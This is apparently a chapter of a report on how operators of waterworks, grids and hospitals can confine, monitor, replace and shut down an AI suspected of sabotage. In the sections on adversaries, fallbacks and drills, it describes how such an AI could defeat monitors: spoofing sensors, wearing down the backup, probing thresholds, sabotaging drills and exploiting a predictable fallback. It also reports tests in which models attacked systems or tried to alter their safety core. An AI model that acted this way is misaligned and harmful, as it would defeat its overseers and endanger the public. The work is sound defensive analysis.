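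The most restrictive measure short of shutdown is to remove the AI's control of the pump and let it only give advice. The AI can then no longer send commands to the equipment, but the plant needs enough trained people to run it by hand, at human speed. This measure fails when staff follow the advice without thinking about it. To guard against that, operators can write down the dose they would choose before they see the AI's recommendation, or compare the recommendation with a simple rule, such as a fixed amount of chlorine per litre of flow. Neither safeguard helps if the AI fails to give a warning, because operators then have no recommendation to check.

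The order of these measures from lightest to heaviest depends on the system. Software that keeps a grid's frequency steady has to act within seconds, too fast for a human to approve each action, so the operator may have no option between capping its actions and replacing it. A hospital AI that flags deteriorating patients already only gives advice, and removing its other tools may not change the risk.

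### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worked on confining untrusted programs for half a century. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be certain that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. This is surprisingly hard to ensure. The program can save the data in a file that its owner reads later, or hide a few bits of information in the bill. It can also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program on the same machine can read a message from the changes in speed.

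A program that isn't allowed to call any other program can't leak information, but Lampson considered this total isolation impractical. He proposed that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The same rule applies to industrial plants. Confining only the dosing AI achieves little if it can ask a scheduling AI to open a valve.

Lampson also mentions that the program "may not perform as advertised", which would harm its customer in another way. He saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program. He moved on to leaks because a customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence to claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace.

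The main problem for a safety-critical system is the one Lampson set aside. The AI at the waterworks can do harm through the chlorine dose, which it must keep controlling, and people may have drunk the water by the time a wrong dose counts as evidence. For channels that a program legitimately needs, Lampson would have the customer determine what goes into them, for example by working out the bill in advance. That doesn't help much here, because staff who worked out every dose in advance wouldn't need the AI.

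He did suggest a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limit how much the channel can carry. A cap on the pump limits harm in the same way. But a fixed cap has to be tight enough for the most dangerous moment, so it restricts the AI more than necessary the rest of the time. It would be better to vary the limit with the state of the plant, so that the AI can act freely as long as there is time to undo what it does.

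### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. A simple, verified monitor watches an untrusted controller. It hands control to a trusted backup before the system leaves its safety envelope, the set of conditions from which the backup can still bring the system to safety. Much of this work builds on the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

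Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify. The other is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs in its own compartment, where it can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or change any. A checker then examines the result, and if the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is correct regardless of who wrote the fast program or what is wrong with it.

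Physical plants are harder because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, though they may still be incorrect. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

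ASTM (2021), an international standards body, has turned the idea into a standard, F3269, for drones with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. According to GlobalSpec, it may also apply to parts of piloted aircraft, and a human may serve as the backup. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain how the parts work together, based on a draft of the current version:

1. An input manager checks the incoming sensor data for consistency, so that bad data doesn't reach the other parts.
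2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's condition, the untrusted function's output or both with a trigger threshold.
3. If the threshold is crossed, the monitor tells a switch to disconnect the untrusted function and connect a recovery function.
4. The recovery function brings the aircraft back to a safe state or keeps it there.
5. Once the aircraft is back in its normal range, the untrusted function may get control back.

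The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the job's required assurance level, but the untrusted function doesn't have to. The monitor should also be simpler than the function it monitors and less likely to fail, as Ancel (2022) explains in a NASA paper on small drones. For every condition in which the untrusted function may operate, designers need a monitor that would detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that could deal with it. If either is missing, they have to build it or keep the aircraft out of that condition.

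Runtime assurance has already saved a life when the untrusted controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount how the automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded to the dive without any information about its cause. An operator who suspects an AI of sabotage also needs protection that works before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

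### When must the backup take over?

A car approaching a wall shows how engineers find the edge of the envelope. An AI drives the car at speed v, and the backup can only brake. The backup's brakes take effect after a reaction time t, then slow the car at a rate a.

During the reaction time, the car covers a distance of vt. Braking from v to zero takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/2a. The backup must therefore take over when the distance to the wall falls to

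d = vt + v²/2a

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. At half the speed it is 15 metres, so the monitor has to keep recalculating the limit as the speed changes. A fixed limit of 50 metres would be needlessly strict in slow traffic and far too short on a motorway.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 49 metres from the wall, is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because this backup can no longer stop it in time. A monitor that waited for visible harm would always step in too late.

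The calculation for the waterworks uses time instead of distance. Suppose treated water takes 60 minutes to reach the first customer, a chlorine test takes 20 minutes and closing the outlet takes 10. The staff must then take the sample within 30 minutes of a bad dose. If they take it later, closing the outlet will protect only the customers further down the line.

### How would an intelligent adversary get around it?

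Runtime assurance has a great advantage against sabotage because the guarantee that Hobbs and colleagues describe doesn't depend on faults being random. If the monitor and backup are correct, the system stays safe for all time whatever the main controller does, even if that controller is malicious.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that runtime assurance's guarantee comes from a mathematical model and no longer holds when the real system departs too far from that model. They also see runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it, and an operator who suspects the AI of sabotage has lost that confidence.

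Suppose the car's monitor always hands over control at 50 metres, but a single assumption behind that distance is wrong.

| What is different | Distance the backup needs | Speed at the wall if it takes over at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | 0 |
| The AI accelerates at 3 m/s² during the backup's reaction time | 57 m | 8 m/s |
| Worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 60 m | 9 m/s |
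| A wet road halves the braking rate to 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | 14 m/s |

The formula assumes that the car holds its speed for the half second before the brakes take effect. Unlike an honest AI, a saboteur would have good reason to accelerate towards a wall in that half second. The designers can guard against this by assuming the worst command at every moment and handing control to the backup at 57 metres. They can also allow for worn brakes and rain. Each allowance makes the backup step in earlier and more often, and a limit of 90 metres would interrupt a lot of safe driving on a dry road.

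The AI may have caused the brake wear itself. If it brakes late and hard at every junction, it stays well inside the envelope, but after some months the backup no longer works as well as the monitor assumes. Stuxnet wore out centrifuges in much the same way while the screens looked normal. At a waterworks, water that is slightly too corrosive may pass every hourly check and still dissolve lead from old pipes over months. The people of Flint, Michigan, were exposed to lead this way after officials switched the city's water source in 2014, though no AI was involved. Operators can add limits on running totals, such as pump starts per month, and test the backup regularly instead of assuming it is as good as new.

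The monitor also needs its own sensors. If it gets the distance to the wall from the AI, the AI can report 80 metres when the true distance is 40. A separate sensor helps only if the AI can't influence what it measures. An AI that controls the sampling pump could send clean water past the monitor's chlorine probe. Using more than one sensor is better because a false reading can make the protection itself dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and two airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

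A saboteur may attack the monitor or the backup directly, as the hackers did with the safety system of the Saudi plant in 2017. Sha says designers must prove that faults in the untrusted part can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that the simple controller will get to run on time, and that it will work despite every fault in a stated list. He suggests building the simple controller into a dedicated chip so that a fault in the operating system can't reach it. Researchers have also tried separation against attackers. In the University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System*, a minimal set of flight software runs apart from everything else, and the team's drone can keep flying and return home after a cyberattack stops the main flight controller. A stopped controller is easier to notice than one that keeps working and misbehaves only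 slightly.

A monitor can miss faults or hazards that its designers left off their list. The car's monitor checks for the wall ahead but has no information about the lorry behind, so an AI could provoke an emergency stop that makes the lorry hit the car. The monitor at the waterworks may check chlorine but not pressure, although low pressure can draw dirty water into the mains. Accidents can expose such gaps too, but an AI that knows the plant well could search for them.

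Under the aviation scheme, the untrusted function can regain control once conditions return to normal. That makes sense after a passing fault, but a saboteur could use repeated takeovers by the backup to learn exactly where the threshold lies and how the backup responds. For a suspected AI, it seems wiser to keep the backup in control until a person has reviewed what happened.

Finally, engineers must be able to work out where the envelope lies. One common method uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note that such a function isn't easy to find when the system uses a learned controller. Simplex needs one mainly for the backup, which is a good reason to keep the backup simple. The envelope is clearer for cars and aircraft, which follow well-known laws of motion, and for power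 grids, whose operators already check that the network would survive the loss of any one line or power station. It is much less clear for an AI that schedules hospital staff or orders spare parts.

### When the guard causes the outage

Many guards in computer security *fail closed*, meaning that they let nothing through when they stop working or can't tell whether to allow it. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a guard of this kind that their company makes for AI agents. It runs as a separate process so that the agent can't rewrite it, and it sits on the only path between the agent and the outside world. If the guard can't be reached or returns an unreadable answer, the action doesn't happen, and if it remains unreachable, the agent has to stop. In the company's own tests, an AI tried 704 times to alter its safety-critical core, and the guard refused every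 attempt.

Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge an attack that their design doesn't prevent. An attacker who floods the guard with requests gets no forbidden action through, but does stop the service. They call the outage real and leave the operator to handle it.

Blocking any command the guard can't verify is often reasonable for software that makes payments, since a late payment is better than a stolen one. At a waterworks, blocking commands can itself cause harm. If the guard blocks every command to the chlorine pump, the dose may stay wrong or drop to nothing. A saboteur could therefore deprive the town of safe water even while the guard follows its rules correctly, simply by making commands hard to verify. It could send thousands of requests, keep its commands right on the limit, or damage a sensor so that the guard can't confirm anything.

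A guard that *fails open*, letting commands through when it can't tell whether they are safe, is no better, because the saboteur then only has to disable it. Simplex avoids both problems by replacing any AI command the monitor rejects with one from the backup, so the plant always has a command. How well this works depends on the quality of the backup, and a saboteur that knows the backup is weak may deliberately trigger the switch to it.

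Where there is no backup controller, operators have to decide in advance what each piece of equipment should do when the guard blocks a command. The right response differs even within one plant. The chlorine pump might hold its last accepted dose for 20 minutes and then switch to a fixed amount per litre of flow, while the valve that drains the reservoir should stay shut. The response also depends on the surroundings. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, to avoid flying over people. An airliner couldn't use this rule because it carries passengers.

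Staff commands need a separate route to the equipment. If they have to queue behind the AI's commands, a flood of AI requests locks out the staff trying to deal with it. Limiting the AI's requests per minute also helps, as long as the guard enforcing the limit drops the excess requests and doesn't stop the whole plant.

### How confinement wears off

Even good restrictions tend to loosen. For example, a waterworks supervisor on a short-staffed night shift might let the AI change doses without approval until morning, and a week later nobody has reversed it. Carlucci and colleagues found that everyday variation in how people work can gradually weaken safeguards without any single failure. They also found that AI companies' published rules named an authority that could widen an AI's deployment before an audit, but none that could narrow it. A waterworks could easily have the same gap, with a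 manager who can give the AI more access but nobody responsible for removing it.

Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. They recommend reviewing all restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. For a suspected AI, the operator could go further and give every exception an end date, after which the restriction returns automatically unless someone signs off on the exception again.

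## What can take over when the AI is removed?

If the staff at the waterworks stop the AI, a simple controller can take over the chlorine pump and add a fixed amount of chlorine per litre of flow. The water stays safe in ordinary conditions, though it may taste worse. But suppose the AI also runs sixty pumps so that every reservoir in the district is full by morning. That job is harder to hand over, because no simple rule does it well and the two engineers who used to do it retired three years ago.

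The table compares the main fallbacks. The times are rough and assume that the operator has prepared in advance.

| Fallback | Time to start | What it can carry | How long it lasts | Does it share the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Minutes with trained staff on site, otherwise hours or days | Slow or simple tasks, but nothing that needs split-second control | Days or weeks, until people tire | Not the AI's goals, but perhaps its sensors |
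| Conventional automation | Under a second if it is already running | Enough to keep the process safe, less efficiently | Indefinitely, with maintenance | Not the AI's goals, but perhaps its sensors or settings the AI chose |
| Earlier version of the AI | Minutes if it is still installed | Nearly everything | Months, until data formats and equipment change | Quite likely |
| Weaker or different model | Minutes to hours | Most tasks, with more mistakes | As long as its supplier supports it | Possibly |
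| Reduced service | Minutes to hours | Only the most urgent needs | Hours to months, depending on what stops | No |

Operators can combine several fallbacks. If a grid company removes an AI that balances supply and demand, turbine governors can handle the first seconds, staff can take over the schedule within the hour, and large factories can agree to use less power until the staff have caught up.

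Reducing the service also lets fewer people run it. Reviewing a day's outage requests by hand takes the California ISO an estimated 40 hours. If a fifth of the requests are urgent, one analyst can review those in a working day and leave the rest for later. But postponing the others delays maintenance, which makes equipment more likely to break down, so this might work for a few weeks but not for a year.

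### Fallbacks that share the flaw

A backup gives full protection only if it doesn't tend to fail at the same time as the system it replaces. Software engineers once hoped to get this independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer.

Knight and Leveson tested the idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

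Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Contact between the students is an unlikely explanation, because programs from different universities failed on the same tests. Several programmers made the same mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, some tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as the others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which leads people working separately to make mistakes in the same places.

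The experiment covered one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the multiplication predicts, not that they are useless. An operator can't easily check how much they add. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. For example, if two programs each fail in 1 hour out of 10,000 and are independent, they fail together on average once in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years, which is too long to test.

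The same thing happens when AI writes the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding tools in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still helped a good deal. Groups of three failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. But the vote gives the wrong answer when two of the three programs make the same mistake.

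Shared mistakes are also common among language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, so an operator that replaced one with the other would change little besides the supplier. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

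Forecasting is closer to what an AI does for a grid or a waterworks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Shared training data is one possible reason. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends heavily on the baseline, since some questions mislead almost everyone. The choice of baseline matters little to an operator, because if two models underestimate demand on the same cold evening, the grid is short of power whether the models are alike or the evening was just hard to predict.

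All of this evidence concerns mistakes. Two models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals, and researchers know much less about how often models share misalignment. One way it can spread is through distillation, in which developers use a "teacher" model to help train a new "student" model, often a smaller one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass from teacher to student even when the teacher only scores what the student writes. The weaker model that a developer offers as a fallback may be a student of the suspected model and share its misalignment, so operators should ask the developer which models helped to train the fallback.

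Going back to an earlier version helps if the misalignment arrived with an update, and test results are mixed on how likely that is. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed a supply-chain attack that the older GPT-5.5 never completed, so going back would probably have helped. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 did serious harm more often than two newer models, so going back to it would have made things worse.

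Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that their AI is a saboteur and, if it is, a 50% chance that the previous version shares the flaw. Switching to the previous version then leaves at least a 5% chance that a saboteur is in control. A fixed-dose controller has no goals, so switching to it reduces that chance to zero, unless the AI has tampered with it. But the controller does the job less well, so the staff have to decide whether the previous version's better performance is worth a 5% risk.

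A replacement can also inherit problems from the AI it replaces. If the suspected AI chose the conventional controller's settings, the controller may continue giving a bad dose. A new model that reads the old one's notes may adopt its plans, and one that uses the same faulty probe will make the same error. It helps to keep a copy of the settings from before the AI was installed and at least one sensor that the AI never used.

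### Compulsory fallbacks and how an AI might exploit them

One proposal is for regulators to require AI providers to keep a plan for taking each system offline quickly without badly disrupting the work it does. In most cases the plan would be to switch to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to no AI at all. Providers may not do this voluntarily, because they keep most of the profit from normal operation while society would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. There is a precedent in the requirement that hospitals keep backup power.

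In the proposal's hypothetical example, written before GPT-5 existed, a company relies on GPT-5, running on OpenAI's servers, to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are conspiring to launch an attack. It notifies its customers and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, rewording the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also becomes quicker to flag attempts to misuse the model, and the customer puts human security experts on call. GPT-5 returns after OpenAI has understood and fixed the problem. Both companies have worked out and tested every step in advance.

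Rerouting is fast because the customer doesn't have to install anything. Speed matters because repairing a model can take hours. When ChatGPT began to produce nonsense in February 2024, OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it. But the developer doesn't know the plant, and a switch that suits most customers might give the waterworks a model that answers too slowly or writes commands in a format the pumps don't accept. Operators therefore need to test the replacement on their own equipment. Developers also retire old models and reuse their computers for new ones, so there may not be enough capacity if thousands of customers need the old model at once. Someone has to decide beforehand which customers get it first, for example whether a hospital comes before an online shop.

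*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) supports safe fallbacks but describes several ways they can fail. One is that a weaker system may be unable to take over safely from where a more capable one left off. For example, an AI that predicts water use very accurately might let the reservoirs run almost empty every afternoon, because it can refill them in time. Staff who took over at five o'clock would then have an hour's water left. Engineers can calculate a safety envelope for robots and self-driving cars, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the open-ended work of language models. At the waterworks, a cruder rule would help, such as never letting a reservoir fall below six hours' supply, though the operator would lose some of the AI's efficiency.

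An AI that plans to do harm later has a reason to make itself indispensable. It could run the plant in ways that only it can manage, or encourage the operator to hand over one more task each month. To an observer, this might look the same as a helpful AI taking on work at a short-staffed company.

The most serious objection is that a capable AI may be able to predict what the fallback will do and exploit it. Suppose an AI is trying to make the water unsafe and can predict that the staff will switch to a fixed chlorine dose if they distrust it. It waits for a storm that washes sewage into the river, then behaves strangely enough to get itself removed. The fixed dose is too low for dirty water, so the fallback causes the harm. If the staff leave the AI in control instead, it can still make the water unsafe by lowering the dose itself.

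Google DeepMind offers this as a possibility and reports no case of it. The AI would need to plan far ahead, know the plant well, and have a fallback with a weakness to exploit. The operator can change the last of these. A controller that raises the dose when an independent sensor detects dirty water would defeat this plan even if the AI knew exactly how the controller worked. Having two fallbacks and letting people choose between them on the day makes the outcome harder to predict. Keeping the fallback secret is less reliable, because an AI that helps run a plant will probably have read its manuals.

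### What manual operation has cost

The best evidence on how people would manage without an AI comes from cyberattacks that forced them to work without their computers.

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, the American government's cyber response team for industrial systems. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that connected the substations to the control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But when ICS-CERT published its account two months later, all three companies were still operating without the full use of their control systems.

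Manual operation worked in Ukraine because the breakers had handles and the crews knew how to use them. It was a good fallback for restoring power, but poorly suited to running a modern grid for months. The crews' task was also simple, since a breaker is either open or closed. If an AI had been choosing how much power to send along each line, the crews would have had to work that out too.

Ransomware, which locks up computers until the victim pays, hit Norsk Hydro, an aluminium company with 35,000 employees, in March 2019. The company isolated its plants from the network, and its updates over the following days show that some parts of the business coped better than others. Power production ran normally, and the smelters kept going with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes fell to about half its normal output in the first days, because some plants couldn't reach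 their production systems. A week after the attack it was back to 70% or 80%, but its unit that makes parts for buildings was still almost at a standstill. The BBC reported that some retired workers came back to help run machines the old way. Hydro estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner, then roughly $65 to $75 million. It reported no safety incidents, but a hospital couldn't lose half its output without harming patients.

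When ransomware hits a hospital, staff may lose patient records, test results and scans all at once and go back to paper. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared American hospitals that suffered an attack with others that hadn't, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. In the first week, the number of patients treated fell by about a fifth. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The paper estimates that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. Counting only patients who were already there makes sense because hospitals under attack send ambulances elsewhere, and new arrivals may be less ill than usual. Still, the estimate rests on a small number of deaths. Ghafur and colleagues studied the 2017 WannaCry attack on English hospitals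 and found fewer admissions but no rise in mortality.

Nearby hospitals also suffer. In May 2021, an attack disrupted four hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that the attackers had not attacked. Compared with the weeks before, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled, from 158 to 360. These neighbours were part of the fallback for the hospitals under attack, but that fallback would fail if every hospital in the city used the same AI and had to remove it on the same day.

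These figures probably overstate the harm from removing a hospital's AI today. Ransomware disables nearly all of a hospital's computer systems, while removing a program that flags deteriorating patients leaves the records and monitors working. Staff can also choose a quiet morning to remove an AI, unless they think it is about to act. But the comparison becomes less reassuring as hospitals depend more on AI. Most of the staff in these cases had worked on paper before or had colleagues who had.

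### When people forget how

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why the people who are supposed to take over from a machine are often badly placed to do it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent ten years watching screens may now be closer to a beginner. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

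Whoever takes over from the AI also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have that time. This may not matter much at the waterworks, because reservoirs change slowly, but on a grid the emergency could be over before the operator has caught up.

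Bainbridge's point about generations may be her most relevant now. The first people to supervise an automated plant learned to run it by hand, and the plant relies on their skill for years, but their successors never learn it. A company can therefore add AI, get through its first emergency without trouble and assume it is prepared, even though the operators who handled the emergency are close to retirement. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

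The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

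If the AI caused that drop, skill can fade within months, even in people who use it every week. But the study was observational. The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, which may have left doctors more rushed, and the patients may have differed. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which is also lower than before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises detection, which suggests that patients or workload explain part of the drop. The result is a warning sign in one task, and it doesn't show how fast a grid controller or a nurse would lose other skills.

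Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. This reduces efficiency somewhat every day, so managers under pressure are likely to cut it first.

### Drills that show whether a fallback works

A written plan to "switch to manual" proves little until someone has tried it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends periodic drills, which also make it harder for an AI to become indispensable without anyone noticing. A drill isn't worth much unless people set a standard for it beforehand. For example, the waterworks might require its staff to bring chlorine and pressure within limits no more than 30 minutes after losing the AI, then keep them there for 72 hours.

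The three days matter because a good team can keep almost any plant running for an afternoon. Over three days, the night shift has to cope too, people get tired, and jobs the AI did in the background start to pile up. Managers should use whoever is on the rota instead of picking their best people. They also need to disconnect the AI's forecasts and dashboards so that staff can't use its advice. Afterwards, they can compare how long it took to regain control, how many limits were broken, how large the backlog was and how many people had to come in on their day off.

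Live drills carry their own risk, so it makes sense to start on a simulator, move to one pumping station on a quiet night, and try the whole plant only after the smaller tests have gone well. A hospital could do the same one ward at a time, with extra staff standing by. Quiet nights are easy, so at some point the drills also have to cover a bad day, at least on a simulator.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. If a fallback fails with probability *p* each time, it passes *n* drills in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fallback that fails 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly drills, so a year without a failed drill can't rule out a failure rate of one in five. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. No operator can rehearse a full shutdown that often,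 but staff can start the backup controller every day and practise single steps every week.

A suspected AI may also interfere with the drill. If it knows the date, it could leave the reservoirs low the evening before, so that the staff struggle and conclude that they can't do without it. Unannounced drills and a record of the plant's state at handover make this harder. The AI shouldn't have access to the results, because it would learn from them where the fallback is weak.

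Someone also has to decide when to use the fallback in a real incident. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents don't name anyone who can order a switch to a weaker trusted model or to people. A drill in which the night operator has to make that decision would show whether anyone at the waterworks can make it.

Carlucci and colleagues also propose that an AI's deployment should never create a dependence that prevents the operator from rolling it back to an earlier state or shutting it down in an emergency. If it does, they say, the AI must not continue safety-relevant work until the operator can do both again. If the loss of either ability has already led to harm, the operator should stop or isolate the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its passwords, and redesign the system before using it again.

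The rule that an AI must stop safety-relevant work while its rollback is broken was written for AI agents that write code inside AI companies, where work can usually wait for the repair. The rule is harder to apply to a waterworks or a grid. If nothing else can run the pumps, ordering the AI to stop safety-relevant work cuts off the water, which is the harm the fallback was meant to prevent. For such systems the rule has to take effect earlier, while there is still something to fall back on. A failed drill could trigger it. The AI would then get no new duties, and people or simpler controllers would take back some of its existing ones until the plant passes again. The same could apply when the last engineer who can run the pumps by hand gives notice, or before an update converts the plant's data into a format the previous version can't read.

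## What can go wrong when the AI is switched off?

Suppose the waterworks has a fallback that passes its drills, and the staff decide to stop the AI that doubled the chlorine dose. If they cut the AI off before the backup controller is running, the pump receives no commands. But preparing the backup could take all afternoon, and meanwhile an AI that may be sabotaging the plant would still be running it. The best order of steps therefore depends on how soon the AI could hurt someone.

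| Step | When there is time | When harm is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the fallback running | Block the harmful action at the equipment itself |
| 2 | Transfer control to the fallback | Put the best available fallback in control |
| 3 | Revoke the AI's credentials | Cut the AI's network connections |
| 4 | Stop the AI | Stop the AI and revoke its credentials |
| 5 | Deal with commands it has already sent | The same |
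| 6 | Preserve the evidence | Preserve whatever evidence is left |
| 7 | Check for lasting changes | The same |
| 8 | Decide whether to restart | The same |

### Handing over control

Staff can usually have the fallback running before it takes control, whether it is a team of people, a simpler controller or another model. At the waterworks, they could run the fixed-dose controller with its output disconnected while the AI stays in control, and check the dose the controller would give against a water sample. They could also fill the reservoirs, call in extra people and wait until demand is low. These steps take time, so it makes sense to tightly cap the AI's commands until the handover.

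The handover itself can do damage if the new controller starts from a different place than the old one left off. Many industrial controllers work out a command by adding two terms. One is proportional to the present error, and the other is a stored term that keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. For a pump that keeps up the pressure in a water main, the rule might be:

pump speed (%) = 2 × pressure shortfall (metres of water) + stored term

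Suppose the pressure is 2 metres too low and the AI is running the pump at 60% of full speed. The backup has been on standby for an hour, unable to correct the shortfall, and its stored term has climbed to 90. The pump would jump from 60% to 94% at the switch, and the surge could burst an old pipe. To prevent this, engineers set the stored term to 60 − 4 = 56 just before the switch. The backup's first command is then 60%, and it adjusts gradually from there. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer*.

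In a perfectly smooth handover, the backup starts from the suspected AI's last setting, even if that was a dangerous dose. Staff are better off starting the backup from a value they have checked with an independent sensor, even if this makes the output jump slightly.

There may also be a moment when both controllers are sending commands, or neither is. Pilots avoid this by saying aloud who has control and waiting for the other pilot to confirm. At the waterworks, a physical switch that connects one controller to the pump and disconnects the other would prevent this too.

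### Cutting off access and stopping the AI

Once the fallback has control, the AI no longer needs access to the plant. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on autonomous AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this interim advice. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency counts logged-in sessions as credentials, along with the keys that programs use to identify themselves. Changing a password may therefore not lock the AI out if it has already logged in and its session stays open.

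Revoking the AI's access can also disable other systems. If the AI shares an account with the system that sends low-pressure alarms, closing the account silences the alarms. The NCSC recommends giving every agent its own identity, which avoids this problem. It also recommends credentials that expire as soon as is practical. These limit what a runaway agent can do, but in a plant they also mean that an honest AI loses control of the pump whenever the service that renews its credentials is down. Before revoking any access, staff should check that they can log in to the equipment without going through the AI.

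The NCSC says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that this may take more than stopping the AI's process. It advises operators to have controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the computers that run the model. An agent is usually a fairly small program on the operator's own machine that sends text to a large model in a data centre and carries out what comes back. Killing that program might stop the agent for only ten seconds, because industrial computers often restart crashed programs automatically. There may also be a second copy on another machine. Without the connection to the model, none of the copies can make new decisions, though they may still finish a script they have already received.

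The NCSC wrote this mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. Many of these organisations can stop an agent at any moment without endangering anyone. A waterworks can do so only if something else is already controlling the pump or can take over in time.

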